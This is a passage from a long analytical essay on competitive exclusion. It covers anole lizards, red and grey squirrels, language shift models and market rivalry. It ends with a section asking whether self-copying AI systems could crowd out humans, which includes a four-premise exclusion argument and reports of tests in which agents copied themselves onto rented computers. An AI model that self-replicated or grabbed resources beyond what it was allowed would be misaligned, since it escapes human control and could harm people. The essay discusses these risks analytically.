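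This niche shift happened within a few months, too quickly for evolution to explain it. The researchers predicted that living on higher, smoother and narrower perches would then select for larger toepads with more lamellae, the scales that help anoles cling. In 2010 they compared six islands that brown anoles had colonised since 1995 with five that remained uncolonised. Green anoles on the invaded islands had larger toepads and more lamellae for their body size. Over roughly 20 generations, the populations had diverged by about 0.09 standard deviations per generation in toepad area and 0.08 in lamella number.

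To test whether climbing had enlarged the lizards' toepads as they grew, the researchers collected pregnant females from four invaded and four uninvaded islands and raised their offspring under identical conditions. The differences remained, so they were probably genetic, although mothers can also influence their offspring without passing on different genes. DNA from 379 lizards showed that green anoles on invaded islands were not especially closely related to one another, which makes it unlikely that large-toed lizards had spread from one invaded island to another.

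Ecological sorting is also unlikely, because brown anoles established themselves on all ten islands where researchers had released them. The invaded and uninvaded islands had similar vegetation. The five uninvaded islands were the five where green anoles perched lowest. If brown anoles had missed five of the 11 islands at random, the probability of this would be 1 in 462.

Together, these tests address more of Schluter and McPhail's criteria than either the finch or the pond study does. The anole study shows that interactions with brown anoles probably caused the shift, but not how much of it was due to competition for food or space. Green and brown anoles overlap in diet and habitat and behave aggressively toward each other, but they may also eat each other's young. Stroud, Giery and colleagues, in *Observing character displacement from process to pattern in a novel vertebrate community*,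 later documented character displacement between brown anoles and *A. cristatellus*, another species with which they had recently come into contact.

### Does divergence lead to coexistence?

Few claims of character displacement have such strong support. Stuart and Losos (2013), in *Ecological character displacement*, reviewed 144 cases and found only nine strong ones in which researchers had ruled out alternative explanations. Fewer than 40% met most of the criteria, according to Quanta Magazine (2014). Germain and colleagues put the share meeting all six at 5%, and report that researchers most often failed to test whether displacement had affected competition.

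These figures measure the quality of the evidence, not how common displacement is. Germain and colleagues argue that the usual methods miss many cases because researchers measure the wrong traits or expect every population to change in the same direction. In one comparison of plants, only two of 11 measured traits had diverged more where the species lived together, so a researcher who had left out those two would have missed the divergence.

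One proposal is to measure how well each species grows when rare. An experimenter would introduce a few individuals of each species into a population of the other, using populations that have evolved together, then repeat the test with populations that have evolved apart. If evolving together has reduced competition, the newcomers should do better when the populations share that history. Reduced competition could turn a species' decline into growth, which would be evolutionary rescue. It could also strengthen coexistence between species that would have persisted anyway, or slow a decline without stopping it. Evidence that two species have diverged does not show which of these outcomes occurred.

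Competition can also make species more similar in ways that help them coexist. A weaker competitor may evolve to use the most important resources more efficiently, becoming more like its rival but also closer to it in competitive ability. In the competition equations, this reduces the difference in fitness that stabilisation has to overcome. Weasels, for example, have more similar teeth where several species live together.

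In 2017, Hausch and colleagues tested the link between evolution and coexistence in seed beetles. The beetles' resource use evolved, but populations that had evolved together grew no better when rare than populations that had evolved apart.

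## Grey and red squirrels in Britain

Red squirrels have had little time to evolve in response to the North American grey squirrels that have replaced them across most of England and Wales. *Impacts and Management*, a history of the greys' introduction to Britain and Italy, dates the first recorded release to 1876, in Cheshire, and counts at least 33 introductions and translocations by 1930. The greys seem to have stayed near the release sites at first, then spread rapidly between 1930 and 1945.

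The UK government's *Grey squirrel policy statement* (2026) estimates that Great Britain has 2.7 million greys and that England has 38,900 reds, which live on the Isle of Wight, on islands in Poole Harbour and across the north. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) gives a figure of 287,000 reds, presumably for the whole UK, since most reds live in Scotland.

This history does not prove that greys caused the decline. Okubo, Maini and colleagues (1989), in *The spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain*, list three explanations: competition, diseases that the greys brought, and environmental changes that would have reduced the reds anyway. The third has a precedent. According to *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels*, reds almost died out in Scotland in the 18th century, long before any greys arrived, after people had cleared much of the woodland. Reintroductions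 helped them recover, and they were most widespread around 1900. But Rushton, Lurz and colleagues (2005) report in *Disease threats posed by alien species* that reds invariably decline after greys colonise an area, which environmental change does not explain.

### Food, young squirrels and types of woodland

Both species eat tree seeds and use the same woods. Kenward and Holm (1989), in *What future for British red squirrels*, report that reds digest acorns less efficiently than greys, and that greys first replaced reds in areas dominated by oak. Greys also eat hazelnuts before they ripen, which leaves fewer for reds to eat or store, and steal from the reds' stores. Wauters, Tosi and Gurnell (2002), in *Interspecific competition in tree squirrels*, found that reds whose ranges overlapped heavily with those of greys took in less energy and weighed less in spring, so they probably raised fewer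 young.

The green anoles avoided some competition by moving higher. Wauters, Gurnell and Martinoli (2002), in *Interspecific competition between native Eurasian red squirrels and alien grey squirrels*, found no similar separation in where or when reds and greys fed at moderate grey densities. Fights are rare, so the competition is mainly exploitative, and it mostly affects the young. In Hamsterley Forest in north-east England, greys reduced the number of juvenile reds but seemed not to affect adults.

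In *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion*, Howell, White and colleagues (2024) model this by letting crowding lower the birth rate while the death rate stays constant. Without disease, their equations are the Lotka–Volterra competition equations in another form. With greys as population 1 and reds as population 2, r₁ is 0.8 per year, r₂ is 0.6 per year, α₁₂ is 0.61 and α₂₁ is 1.6. Only the carrying capacities depend on the woodland, and the table gives them in squirrels per square kilometre.

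| | Mixed, mostly broadleaf | Conifer |
|---|---|---|
| K₁ (greys) | 80 | 10 |
| K₂ (reds) | 60 | 23 |
| α₁₂K₂ (must be below K₁ for greys to invade) | 36.6 | 14.0 |
| α₂₁K₁ (must be below K₂ for reds to invade) | 128 | 16 |
| Outcome | Greys exclude reds | Reds exclude greys |

Without greys, red squirrels reach more than twice the density in broadleaf woods that they do in conifer forest. Conifer forest is still a refuge for them because greys do so much worse there. Since α₁₂α₂₁ is 0.976, stable coexistence within a single wood is almost impossible, as it would require K₁ to be between 0.61 and 0.625 times K₂.

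Both species can still persist in a landscape that contains both kinds of woodland. In *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*, Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003) studied Craigvinean Forest in Scotland, where the two species had lived together for up to 30 years. Reds favoured Norway spruce, while greys favoured the mixed woodland along the river.

The conifer blocks have to be large for reds to survive, because greys keep arriving from the broadleaf woods around them. Howell and colleagues simulated this on a grid of one-kilometre squares. When conifer and mixed woodland alternated in blocks two kilometres across, greys replaced reds everywhere. With five-kilometre blocks, reds survived in all the conifer blocks if there was no disease. In a ten-kilometre conifer block surrounded by mixed woodland, reds survived even with disease, although they occupied less of the block.

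### Why competition alone was too slow

Tompkins, White and Boots (2003), in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease*, found that competition alone could not explain how quickly reds disappeared from Norfolk. In their model, a few greys entering a full population of reds took about 15 years to replace them.

Even that decline may be too fast. With the values above, the model's birth rate for reds falls to −0.28 a year when greys fill a broadleaf wood, so reds decline at 0.68 a year although their death rate is only 0.4. A real birth rate cannot fall below zero. Rushton and colleagues use an adult mortality of 23% a year, and at that rate a population with no surviving young would take almost nine years to shrink by 90%. At Formby in Merseyside, a single outbreak of squirrelpox in 2008 reduced the density of reds by 90%.

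Greys carry the squirrelpox virus but rarely become ill, whereas most infected reds die within about two weeks. Ecologists had mostly discounted the disease because they rarely saw sick reds, but in 2002 Tompkins, Sainsbury and colleagues argued in *Parapoxvirus causes a deleterious disease in red squirrels* that it might be a significant part of the greys' impact. When Tompkins, White and Boots added the virus to their competition model, the predicted time for greys to replace reds fell to about seven years.

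The virus does much of its damage while greys are still rare. The first infected greys start an epidemic that spreads from red to red. If the epidemic reduces the reds from 60 to 15 per square kilometre, for example, greys can increase at 0.71 a year instead of 0.43. As greys become common, they infect the remaining reds, which also face growing competition for food. This is a form of apparent competition, with a virus in place of the shared predator. A constant α₂₁ cannot represent the virus's effect, because one infected grey arriving among healthy reds does far more harm than another grey arriving after the epidemic.

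Howell and colleagues updated the model with field data showing that greys catch the virus repeatedly and that about 25% carry it at any time, ten times the level in the earlier model. Greys still replaced reds considerably faster with the virus than without it, but the higher infection level mattered less than one might expect because most reds had gone by the time infection was common among greys. The result depended mainly on how easily reds infect each other.

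Howell and colleagues estimated this transmission rate from the Formby outbreak by finding the lowest value that produced a 90% fall in red numbers. At this rate, an epidemic needs at least 32 reds per square kilometre, more than conifer forest supports. If transmission between reds were only as high as between greys, the virus would make little difference to replacement, so the model's conclusion relies heavily on one outbreak. While conservationists kept greys out of Formby, the infection died out and the reds returned to their previous density. This is evidence that the virus does not exclude reds by itself.

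Rushton and colleagues compared observed losses of range and reported a much larger difference, with reds declining 17 to 25 times faster where the virus was present. Reds lost 76 square kilometres a year in Cumbria and 92 in Norfolk, which had the virus, compared with 4.4 in Scotland and 3.6 in Italy, which did not. The ratio does not isolate the effect of the virus, because the four regions also differed in habitat and landscape, and the area lost also depends on the length of the invasion front.

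The researchers' own simulation followed individual squirrels through the woods of Cumbria and roughly reproduced the decline there, from about 240 occupied two-kilometre squares in 1997 to fewer than 50 in 2002. But they left out competition, and because they had no published data on how often squirrels met or infected each other, they chose the values that fitted best. The good fit shows that disease could have caused the decline, but not that competition was unimportant.

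Greys also replaced reds in Italy, where the virus is absent, and in southern Scotland before the virus arrived. Competition can therefore exclude reds without disease, though usually more slowly. The virus and the greys did not always spread together, a problem that remains unresolved. Wildlife Online's *What is squirrel pox & when did it arrive in Britain?* notes that in some regions the disease seems to have appeared several years before the greys.

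### Trapping and shooting

A single cull reduces the number of greys but doesn't change r₁ or K₁. If it kills 60% of the greys in a broadleaf wood without reds, 32 per square kilometre remain, and under the equations they recover to 72 in a little over three years. Continuous trapping raises the death rate, which lowers both r₁ and K₁. In the competition model without disease, an extra death rate of 0.43 a year, equivalent to killing about 35% of the greys annually, would stop them from invading a red population at carrying capacity. Eliminating greys from a wood with no reds would require an extra death rate above 0.8, or about 55% a year.

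These thresholds are too low for a real invasion front, where new greys keep arriving. In Rushton and colleagues' simulation of Cumbria, which included immigration and disease, protecting the reds required killing more than 60% of greys each year.

When trapping stops, the death rate returns to normal, and any greys that remain or arrive can increase again. Islands are the best candidates for complete removal because greys can return less easily. On Anglesey, off north-west Wales, a campaign that began in the late 1990s cleared the greys, and reds spread back through the island's woods. But greys can still cross from the mainland, so the island needs continued monitoring.

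Most remaining English reds live on the mainland, where greys have to be controlled indefinitely. The UK government says that landowners often call current methods ineffective because they have to repeat the work every year. It also says that, according to monitoring in northern England, controlling greys has stopped the decline in the reds' range. These claims are compatible, because control may protect the reds even if it works only while it continues. Volunteers reportedly carried out 80% of the recorded control across that range in 2024, so control could weaken if they lost interest.

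Disease can still threaten reds where greys are kept scarce. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* (Shuttleworth, Everest and colleagues, 2022) describes outbreaks in a Welsh population of reds that lived alongside greys. Howell and colleagues recommend controlling greys in a buffer zone around surviving red populations to reduce infection and immigration.

### The return of pine martens

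Pine martens, native predators related to weasels, also raise the greys' death rate, without people having to repeat the work each year. Sheehy and Lawton reported in 2014 that the grey population in part of Ireland had crashed after martens recovered. In 2018, Sheehy and colleagues concluded that martens had reversed the decline of reds in Scotland by suppressing greys. In *Restoring vertebrate predator populations* (2022), Twining, Lawton and colleagues combined several decades of data and found rapid declines in greys across whole landscapes.

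Martens eat both species but catch greys more often. Twining and colleagues found support for the idea that greys are especially vulnerable because they did not evolve with this predator. The difference in vulnerability matters because martens also help greys by eating reds, their competitors. If martens added 0.1 a year to the reds' death rate, the extra death rate needed to keep greys out of a wood full of reds would rise from 0.43 to about 0.50.

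Martens may also help without eliminating greys. Howell and colleagues' values imply that greys on their own need a density of about 41 per square kilometre to sustain the virus. If martens kept them below that density, they would remove a source of infection for nearby reds.

The pattern across Ireland and Scotland is good evidence that martens suppress greys, but nobody assigned martens to forests at random, so other differences between the forests may have contributed. It is uncertain whether the same will happen in England. The Independent's *Grey squirrels could be given contraceptives to control invasive species* reports that conservationists released 35 martens in the Forest of Dean between 2019 and 2021, and Forestry England is still monitoring their effect on greys. The benefit should last as long as the martens do, which depends on people leaving them enough woodland and not killing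 them.

### Contraceptives, gene drives and vaccines

The government is also supporting research on an oral contraceptive for greys. Hindustan Times' *A weapon that could help red squirrels in their Battle of Britain* describes a hazelnut butter bait in a feeder whose door opens only for heavier squirrels. The feeder admits 90% of adult greys and no reds. According to the pest-control trade body BPCA, more than 90% of the greys in the study population visited the bait in an earlier trial with a harmless dye.

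In Howell and colleagues' equations, greys have a maximum birth rate of 1.2 a year and a death rate of 0.4, so a contraceptive would have to make about two-thirds of them infertile for an isolated population to die out. If reds filled the wood, making about half the greys infertile would be enough to stop them from invading. The feeder trials suggest that this coverage is possible, though some greys that visit a feeder might not become infertile. Even if every grey were infertile, the population would take about 1.7 years to halve, and the survivors would still eat the reds' food and carry the virus in the meantime. If baiting stopped, untreated young and immigrants would restore the birth rate.

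It is too early to rely on the contraceptive. ShootingUK reported in October 2026 that it was still five years away, although a Hindustan Times article calls its potency proven and says it will be ready after field trials in Northumberland.

A gene drive would spread infertility by making the genes that cause it more likely to pass to offspring. Unlike bait, it could keep working after its release. Releasing one legally requires authorisation, and the UK government says understanding the environmental risk would take a significant programme of work.

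A squirrelpox vaccine for reds would reduce deaths from disease but would not change K₁, K₂ or either competition coefficient. In the models, greys would still replace reds in broadleaf woodland, but more slowly. At the Formby transmission rate, preventing an epidemic would require about 46% of reds to be immune at a density of 60 per square kilometre, and about 64% at Formby's density of 90. Conservationists would have to keep vaccinating young reds, and unvaccinated reds could still die from squirrelpox caught from greys. The government's 2026 policy includes research on fertility control but does not mention a squirrelpox vaccine.

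Forest managers can also change the carrying capacities by keeping large areas of conifers. The effect lasts as long as the trees do, but it conflicts with the aim of planting more broadleaved woodland, which supports many more greys.

### Costs and killing

Greys damage trees by stripping their bark. The UK government estimates the annual cost in England and Wales at £37 million, including £14.1 million spent on control. The rest is lost timber, restocking and lost carbon storage. Landowners may therefore have a reason to control greys even where there are no reds. *Plague of squirrels threatens farmers' tree planting efforts* (Dunn, November 2026) reported calls for more control that winter because rising grey populations threatened new planting.

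Public payments are small by comparison. *Squirrels* (Creagh, 2026), a ministerial answer to Parliament, gives a rate of £60 per hectare. *Grey squirrel control payments* (ShootingUK, 2026) reports that the environment department had paid £95,965 since March and committed £755,655 a year. At £60 per hectare, that commitment would cover about 12,600 hectares, or roughly 1% of England's woodland.

The moral objection to culling is that it kills large numbers of animals that can suffer, and may have to continue indefinitely, to protect a species that is still common in much of Europe. Supporters reply that without conservation work, reds could disappear from almost all of England and Wales within ten years, according to squirrel charities. Leaving greys alone also causes suffering, because they spread squirrelpox, which gives reds ulcerated sores around the eyes and mouth and kills most of those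 infected.

A moderate cull can kill more animals over time than a severe one. A logistic population grows fastest at half its carrying capacity, which for greys in a broadleaf wood without reds is 40 per square kilometre. Holding them at that density means killing about 16 per square kilometre each year, while holding them at ten means killing about seven. Complete removal from an island could end the killing, but the last few greys are the hardest to find, so the approach that kills the fewest animals may also be the most expensive per squirrel.

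## Competing languages, technologies and firms

Competing languages can gain speakers from each other, as when Welsh speakers raise children who speak only English, whereas red squirrels cannot turn into grey ones. Before applying the competition equations to languages, products or companies, researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an individual, what replaces birth and death, and what limits growth.

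| | Individual | What replaces birth | What replaces death | What limits growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | A speaker | A child or adult learns the language | A speaker dies or gives it up | People, and occasions to speak |
| Products | A unit in use or a yearly sale | A purchase | A customer scraps it or stops buying | Customers' needs and money |
| Firms | A company | A founding | A closure | Customers, workers and capital |

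In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman applied the competition equations to populations of organisations, counting each organisation as one individual, so a corner shop counts as much as a supermarket chain. If population is measured by sales instead, it can grow when an existing company sells more, even if no new firm is founded.

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, new individuals come only from existing ones, so a population that reaches zero stays there. This is roughly true of a language that children learn from their parents. But Cornish, which died out at the end of the eighteenth century, has recently been revived, and a manufacturer can bring back a discontinued product. One person can also speak two languages or own two competing devices, so one language or device can gain users without the other losing any.

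### A model of switching

The best-known model of language competition is not a Lotka–Volterra model. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, kept the total population fixed and let people switch between two languages, X and Y. If x is the share who speak X, then

dx/dt = c[(1 − x)xᵃs − x(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − s)].

The first term is the flow of Y speakers to X, and the second is the flow in the other direction. The status of X, s, lies between 0 and 1 and represents the social and economic opportunities it offers. The status of Y is 1 − s. The constant c sets the speed of switching, and the exponent a determines how strongly a language's attractiveness depends on its share of speakers. In the model, everyone speaks exactly one language and can meet everyone else.

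Abrams and Strogatz fitted this equation to data on endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. Their published examples were Scottish Gaelic in Sutherland, Quechua in Huánuco, and Welsh in Monmouthshire and in Wales as a whole. Where they lacked a series of censuses, they used the ages of speakers in a single census. They reconstructed part of Quechua's history from the share of Catholic masses offered in the language. The exponent averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The status of the endangered language in the published examples ranged from 0.26 to 0.46.

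An exponent of 1.31 means that doubling a language's share makes it about 2.5 times as attractive. A very rare language attracts almost nobody, and its few speakers leave at a rate of c(1 − s), so it declines even if its status is 0.9. Because neither language can grow when rare, one always disappears, and which one can depend on the starting shares. A language with a status of 0.4 survives only if it starts with more than about 79% of the speakers. This resembles founder control, although the equation has no carrying capacities or competition coefficients.

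If a is exactly 1, the equation becomes dx/dt = c(2s − 1)x(1 − x), and the higher-status language replaces the other along a logistic curve. If a is below 1, a rare language attracts disproportionately many speakers, so both survive. If the exponents were normally distributed, their mean of 1.31 and standard deviation of 0.25 would put about one region in nine below 1.

Abrams and Strogatz also argued that exclusion follows from milder assumptions than this formula. They required the rate of switching to a language to rise smoothly with its share of speakers, x, and its status, s, and to be zero if either is zero. These assumptions do not guarantee exclusion. A switching rate of sx/(x + 0.1) satisfies them, but it rises steeply with x at first and then levels off, so a language with a status of 0.4 would settle at 38% of the speakers. The prediction that one language dies therefore depends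 on how the switching rate varies with share, and choosing only endangered languages for the data may have favoured curves that produce extinction.

The model in *Language extinction and linguistic fronts* fits the same data on language decline at least as well as the Abrams–Strogatz equation. In *Geographical modelling of language decline*, Brown and Wrathmall (2023) simulated the decline of Cornish on a map, with people influenced mainly by those living nearby. When neither language had a built-in advantage, a stable boundary formed between Cornish and English. Cornish died out only when they added enough bias toward English. They scaled the timeline of each simulation to end in 1800, so it could not predict the date of extinction, but it could still be compared with the actual speed of decline at different stages.

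### Can bilinguals keep both languages alive?

Most people in Galicia, in north-west Spain, speak both Galician and Castilian Spanish. In *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, Mira and Paredes (2005) added a bilingual group to the Abrams–Strogatz model to account for such speakers. They also added a parameter k, between 0 and 1, for how similar the two languages are, because people can keep both more easily when the languages are similar.

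Their equations are easier to read in terms of u, the share of people who know Galician, and v, the share who know Spanish, with bilinguals included in both:

du/dt = c[(1 − u)suᵃ − (1 − k)u(1 − s)vᵃ],
dv/dt = c[(1 − v)(1 − s)vᵃ − (1 − k)vsuᵃ].

People learn a language at a rate that depends on its status and how many people know it. The factor 1 − k reduces the rate at which people lose a language. If k is high enough, learning can balance loss so that both languages persist.

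This coexistence is weaker than the kind in the competition equations. With *a* above 1, either language still declines when very few people know it, so it can survive only if it starts with enough speakers. *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete* (2010) gives an example in which X has a status of 0.53 and *k* is 0.55. If 15% of people start out speaking only Y and the rest speak either X or both languages, Y dies out when 1% are bilingual but survives when 2% are.

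Two published fits for Galicia lead to opposite forecasts. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) used a 2008 survey divided by age group, while the earlier fit used data from before 1978.

| Fit | Exponent a | Status of Galician | Similarity k | Forecast from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira and Paredes | 1.50 | 0.26 | 0.80 | Galician dies out |
| Seoane and Mira | 1.31 | 0.46 | 0.71 | Both languages can persist |

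With the first set of values, the languages would coexist only if k were above about 0.86. The 2010 paper, which uses the same values for status and similarity, also predicts the eventual loss of Galician, but it does not predict that bilinguals will disappear within this century or the next. With the second set, the equations have a stable equilibrium at which about 16% speak only Galician, 30% speak only Spanish and 54% speak both.

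Mira and Paredes left out later data because political support for Galician, including official status, began to raise its position in 1978. Their forecast therefore assumed a status that the government was already changing. Policy may explain much of the difference between the two fits, but not necessarily all, since the exponent and the similarity changed too. Neither paper reports testing its forecast on surveys left out of the fit.

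The forecast also depends on who counts as bilingual. Galicians in the 2008 survey could say that they spoke only one language, mostly one, or both equally. Seoane and Mira counted everyone who spoke mostly one language or both equally as bilingual. In their model, bilinguals attract people to a language as strongly as monolinguals do. They describe an alternative by Minett and Wang in which only monolinguals attract others and one language always dies. Heinsalu, Patriarca and Léonard varied the influence of bilinguals and found that the languages could coexist only if that influence exceeded a threshold. *A behavioural model of minority language shift* raises a related problem with census data, because people who know a minority language may seldom use it.

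### Shared limits and separate uses

Some language models do include logistic growth. Kandler (2009), in *Demography and Language Competition*, describes one by Pinasco and Romanelli in which each group of speakers has its own carrying capacity and language 1 also wins speakers from language 2:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − N₁/K₁) + cN₁N₂,
dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − N₂/K₂) − cN₁N₂.

Here c is the rate of conversion. These are Lotka–Volterra equations in which the coefficient for language 2's effect on language 1 is negative, because language 2 supplies language 1 with new speakers. If the capacities are 1,000 and 800, both growth rates are 0.02 a year and c is 0.00001, α₁₂ is −0.5 and α₂₁ is 0.4. The groups settle at about 1,167 and 333 speakers. Language 2 persists because its speakers have children faster than they convert.

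That result requires the two groups to have separate carrying capacities. Kandler and Steele objected that people in the same place depend on the same land, houses and jobs, whatever language they speak. When they gave both groups a single carrying capacity, the two languages could no longer coexist. Once speakers of language 1 fill the available places, speakers of language 2 cannot increase in number but continue to switch to language 1. Separate carrying capacities are reasonable for groups in different territories, but using them for a mixed city assumes a separation that the model was supposed to explain.

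People can also use two languages on different occasions rather than in different places. In *Language shift, bilingualism and the future of Britain's Celtic languages*, Kandler, Unger and Steele (2010) considered a minority language that people still prefer in some part of life, while English dominates elsewhere. This is the closest linguistic equivalent of a separate niche. A language that people need at school or in chapel can keep gaining learners even when it is rare in shops and offices.

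Policy can have the same effect. If schools produce 500 new speakers a year and 2% of speakers die or abandon the language without passing it on, the number of speakers will settle at 25,000. A smaller population will grow toward that number because it loses fewer than 500 speakers a year. Abrams and Strogatz likewise found that both languages could persist if a government raised the status of a declining language in response to its losses. They cited Quebec French as an example of policy slowing a decline. In both cases, coexistence depends on the government continuing the policy.

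### A newer test with six language pairs

In *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism* (2025), Yang, Ye and colleagues fitted models to six cases: French and English in Canada and in Montreal, Spanish and English in the United States, Gaelic and English in Scotland, Welsh and English in Wales, and Catalan and Spanish in Catalonia. They concluded that bilingualism usually slows the shift from the minority language to the majority one, and never speeds it up.

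Their model divides people into two monolingual groups and one bilingual group, with a constant rate for each of the six possible switches between groups. If these rates are all positive and the population size is constant, the population always ends up as a mixture of all three groups. The model therefore cannot be used to test the claim that one language must disappear. The rates would not be constant if a language lost its appeal as it became rare.

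The Catalan data and the American data each cover only four dates. Each date gives two independent percentages, since the three groups add up to 100%, so the model fits six switching rates and the prestige of both languages to just eight numbers. The fitted rates are also hard to believe. In Montreal, English-only speakers become French-only speakers at a rate of 0.3371 a year, so about 29% of them would switch in the first year. Large flows in opposite directions can cancel out, so the model can match the net change in the data even if both flows are far too high.

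Prestige is even harder to estimate. One language's prestige always multiplies the same three switching rates, and the other's multiplies the remaining three, so doubling a language's prestige and halving its three rates leaves the predictions unchanged. The data alone are not enough to determine whether the two languages have equal prestige, so the answer must depend on the values that Yang and colleagues considered plausible beforehand.

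The finding about bilinguals partly reflects how the model counts speakers. In a model without a bilingual group, every change of language counts as direct. Adding the group means that some of the change passes through bilinguals, so the direct rate tends to fall. The lower rate does not show that Welsh would have declined faster if nobody had spoken both languages.

Newer models also allow more outcomes. In simulations from *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (2025), the numbers of bilinguals and majority-language monolinguals can rise and fall in cycles. Researchers would need records covering several cycles to find out whether this happens with real languages.

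### Rivals, victims and partners in the market

Analysts can estimate the competition coefficients for two products with the same regression that ecologists use for two populations, replacing growth per individual with the percentage growth of each product's yearly sales.

The sign of each coefficient describes the relationship. Positive still means harm, though business researchers often use the opposite convention.

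| α₁₂ | α₂₁ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The products are rivals |
| Positive | Zero | Product 2 harms product 1 and is unaffected |
| Positive | Negative | Product 2 grows at the expense of product 1 |
| Negative | Negative | Each product helps the other |

Carl Pistorius and James Utterback, who study innovation, argued in 1997 that technologies can compete, benefit each other, or have a predator–prey relationship. They noted that one type of interaction can turn into another. For example, an early electric tool might increase interest in a whole class of tools before it takes customers from the older kind. Fitting one constant α to the whole period would average the help and the harm, so the products might appear to have hardly affected each other.

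The forecaster Theodore Modis used the coefficients both to describe companies and to advise them. A firm could try to change the coefficients through its prices, advertising or product design. The model is therefore useful for discussing strategy, but the coefficients are a poor basis for long-term forecasts if managers can change them quickly.

Ribeiro also applied the equations to income, treating the richest 1% of Brazilians and the other 99% as competing populations measured by their shares of total income. He reported that the two groups were mostly in stable coexistence between 1982 and 2008. But the rich group cannot be excluded, because the richest 1% by definition receives at least 1% of the income. And since the two shares add up to 100%, the data have the same weakness as a replacement series in ecology.

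### Why a good fit can give a bad forecast

A new technology's market share tends to follow an S-shaped curve. The Lotka–Volterra equations produce this curve if two technologies compete for a single resource and respond to it equally strongly. The Abrams–Strogatz model produces it when its exponent a is 1. But the curve also appears when two products do not affect each other.

Suppose sales of an old product grow at 5% a year and those of a new one at 30%, both compounded continuously. If the new product starts with 1% of total sales, it has 60% after 20 years, and its share follows a logistic curve exactly. Sales of the old product have meanwhile grown 2.7-fold. Anyone who saw only the shares would conclude that the new product was driving the old one out.

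Sales figures in absolute numbers avoid that mistake but can lead to another. Suppose demand for the old product falls by 50 units a year from 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the new product, while sales of the new one rise by 100 units a year from zero. Old sales plus half of new sales then equal 1,000 every year. This matches a zero-growth line with an α₁₂ of 0.5, although the new product has taken no sales from the old one. The mistake would become obvious if the new product were withdrawn and sales of the old one failed to recover.

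Carrying capacities are especially hard to estimate early on, when forecasts would be most valuable. If sales start at 10 units and grow logistically with an r of 0.5 a year, they reach 110 after five years if K is 1,000 and 115 if K is 2,000. An ordinary error in the sales figures could hide that difference, even though one market will eventually be twice as large as the other. Later data make K easier to estimate, but by then prices, incomes and regulations may have changed it.

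Competitors can also respond to the forecast. A firm that the equations predict will fail may survive by finding customers whom its rival serves badly, which lowers the competition coefficient. A firm may be able to change its product within a year, while birds need generations of selection to change their diets.

*Why winners sometimes take all, and sometimes don't*, a business essay published by Every, uses the competitive exclusion principle to explore why more markets don't have a single winner. It argues that markets change before one firm can take over, and that apparently identical competitors such as Uber and Lyft differ in ways that matter to customers. Both explanations are plausible and have counterparts in ecology. But the essay gives no competition coefficients or sales data to show which one applies, and it is as easy to find some difference between two surviving firms as between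 two surviving species.

A stronger test would leave the last few years of sales out of the fit and then predict them. The estimated coefficients improve the forecast only if the competition model predicts those sales better than both two separately fitted logistic curves and the assumption that both products keep their current growth rates. Even accurate predictions would not prove that one product caused the other's decline, because a shift in demand could affect both.

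Companies can investigate causes more directly than most ecologists can. A retailer could cut the price of one product in randomly chosen towns and compare a rival product's sales there with its sales in other towns. This would be the equivalent of an ecologist's pulse experiment. It would measure the rival's losses before either manufacturer could redesign its product, but the resulting coefficient would apply only while customers and competitors kept behaving the same way.

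## Would humans and self-copying AI systems exclude each other or coexist?

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes chips, electricity and, indirectly, land. People need electricity and land too, so several writers have asked whether the competitive exclusion principle applies to humans and AI systems. The argument that AI systems would exclude humans has four premises:

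1. AI systems form a population that maintains and enlarges itself.
2. They draw on a limit that they share with humans, such as land, energy, materials or income.
3. Their number, multiplied by the harm each one does, comes to exceed the human carrying capacity.
4. Nothing changes these quantities before humans die out.

Under the equations, AI systems could eliminate humans without being hostile to them or gaining anything from their loss, just as cattle can eliminate a bird species by trampling its nests.

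### Counting AI systems

The unit for counting AI systems is not obvious, because a single model can run as thousands of copies, while a stored copy that nobody runs uses almost no resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. Gause measured his yeasts by volume for a similar reason.

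With AI systems as population 1 and humans as population 2, humans can grow when rare if α₂₁K₁ is below K₂. If K₂ is 10 billion people and each AI instance displaces 0.01 of a person, the threshold for K₁ is 10 billion divided by 0.01, or 1 trillion instances. Serious harm would come well before extinction. If K₁ were 500 billion and humans had no effect on AI numbers, the human population would settle at 5 billion.

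Reducing the harm per instance raises the threshold. At 0.0001 of a person per instance, the threshold is 100 trillion. If K₁ grows without limit, any fixed positive harm per instance is therefore enough to exclude humans.

But the harm may change as K₁ grows. Suppose farmland limits the human population and solar farms power the AI systems. Ten billion people fed by 50 million square kilometres, roughly the area farmed today, would have 5,000 square metres each. If a solar farm averages 10 watts per square metre, an instance that draws 500 watts needs 50 square metres. It therefore displaces 0.01 of a person if all of that land would otherwise grow food. A trillion instances would need all the farmland and use more than a hundred times as much electricity as the world does now.

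If better chips halved the power that each instance needs, the same land would support twice as many instances, but each would displace half as many people, so the total displaced, α₂₁K₁, would stay the same. Growth in K₁ therefore threatens humans only if AI systems take more of what humans need, or do some other harm that does not shrink as they become more efficient.

### Do AI systems maintain themselves?

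At present, people build the chips and data centres, supply the power and decide which models to run. If they stopped, the AI systems would stop too. Humans therefore have a positive effect on AI systems, so the two are not yet competitors in the sense of the equations. A negative α₁₂ would represent some of this help but understate the dependence. The equations give each population its own carrying capacity, and AI systems currently have none without humans.

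Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves, usually by giving an agent tools and asking it to start a working copy on another machine. Some agents have succeeded. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models could do many of the separate steps, such as setting up copies on rented computers, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they may now have less trouble with these tasks.

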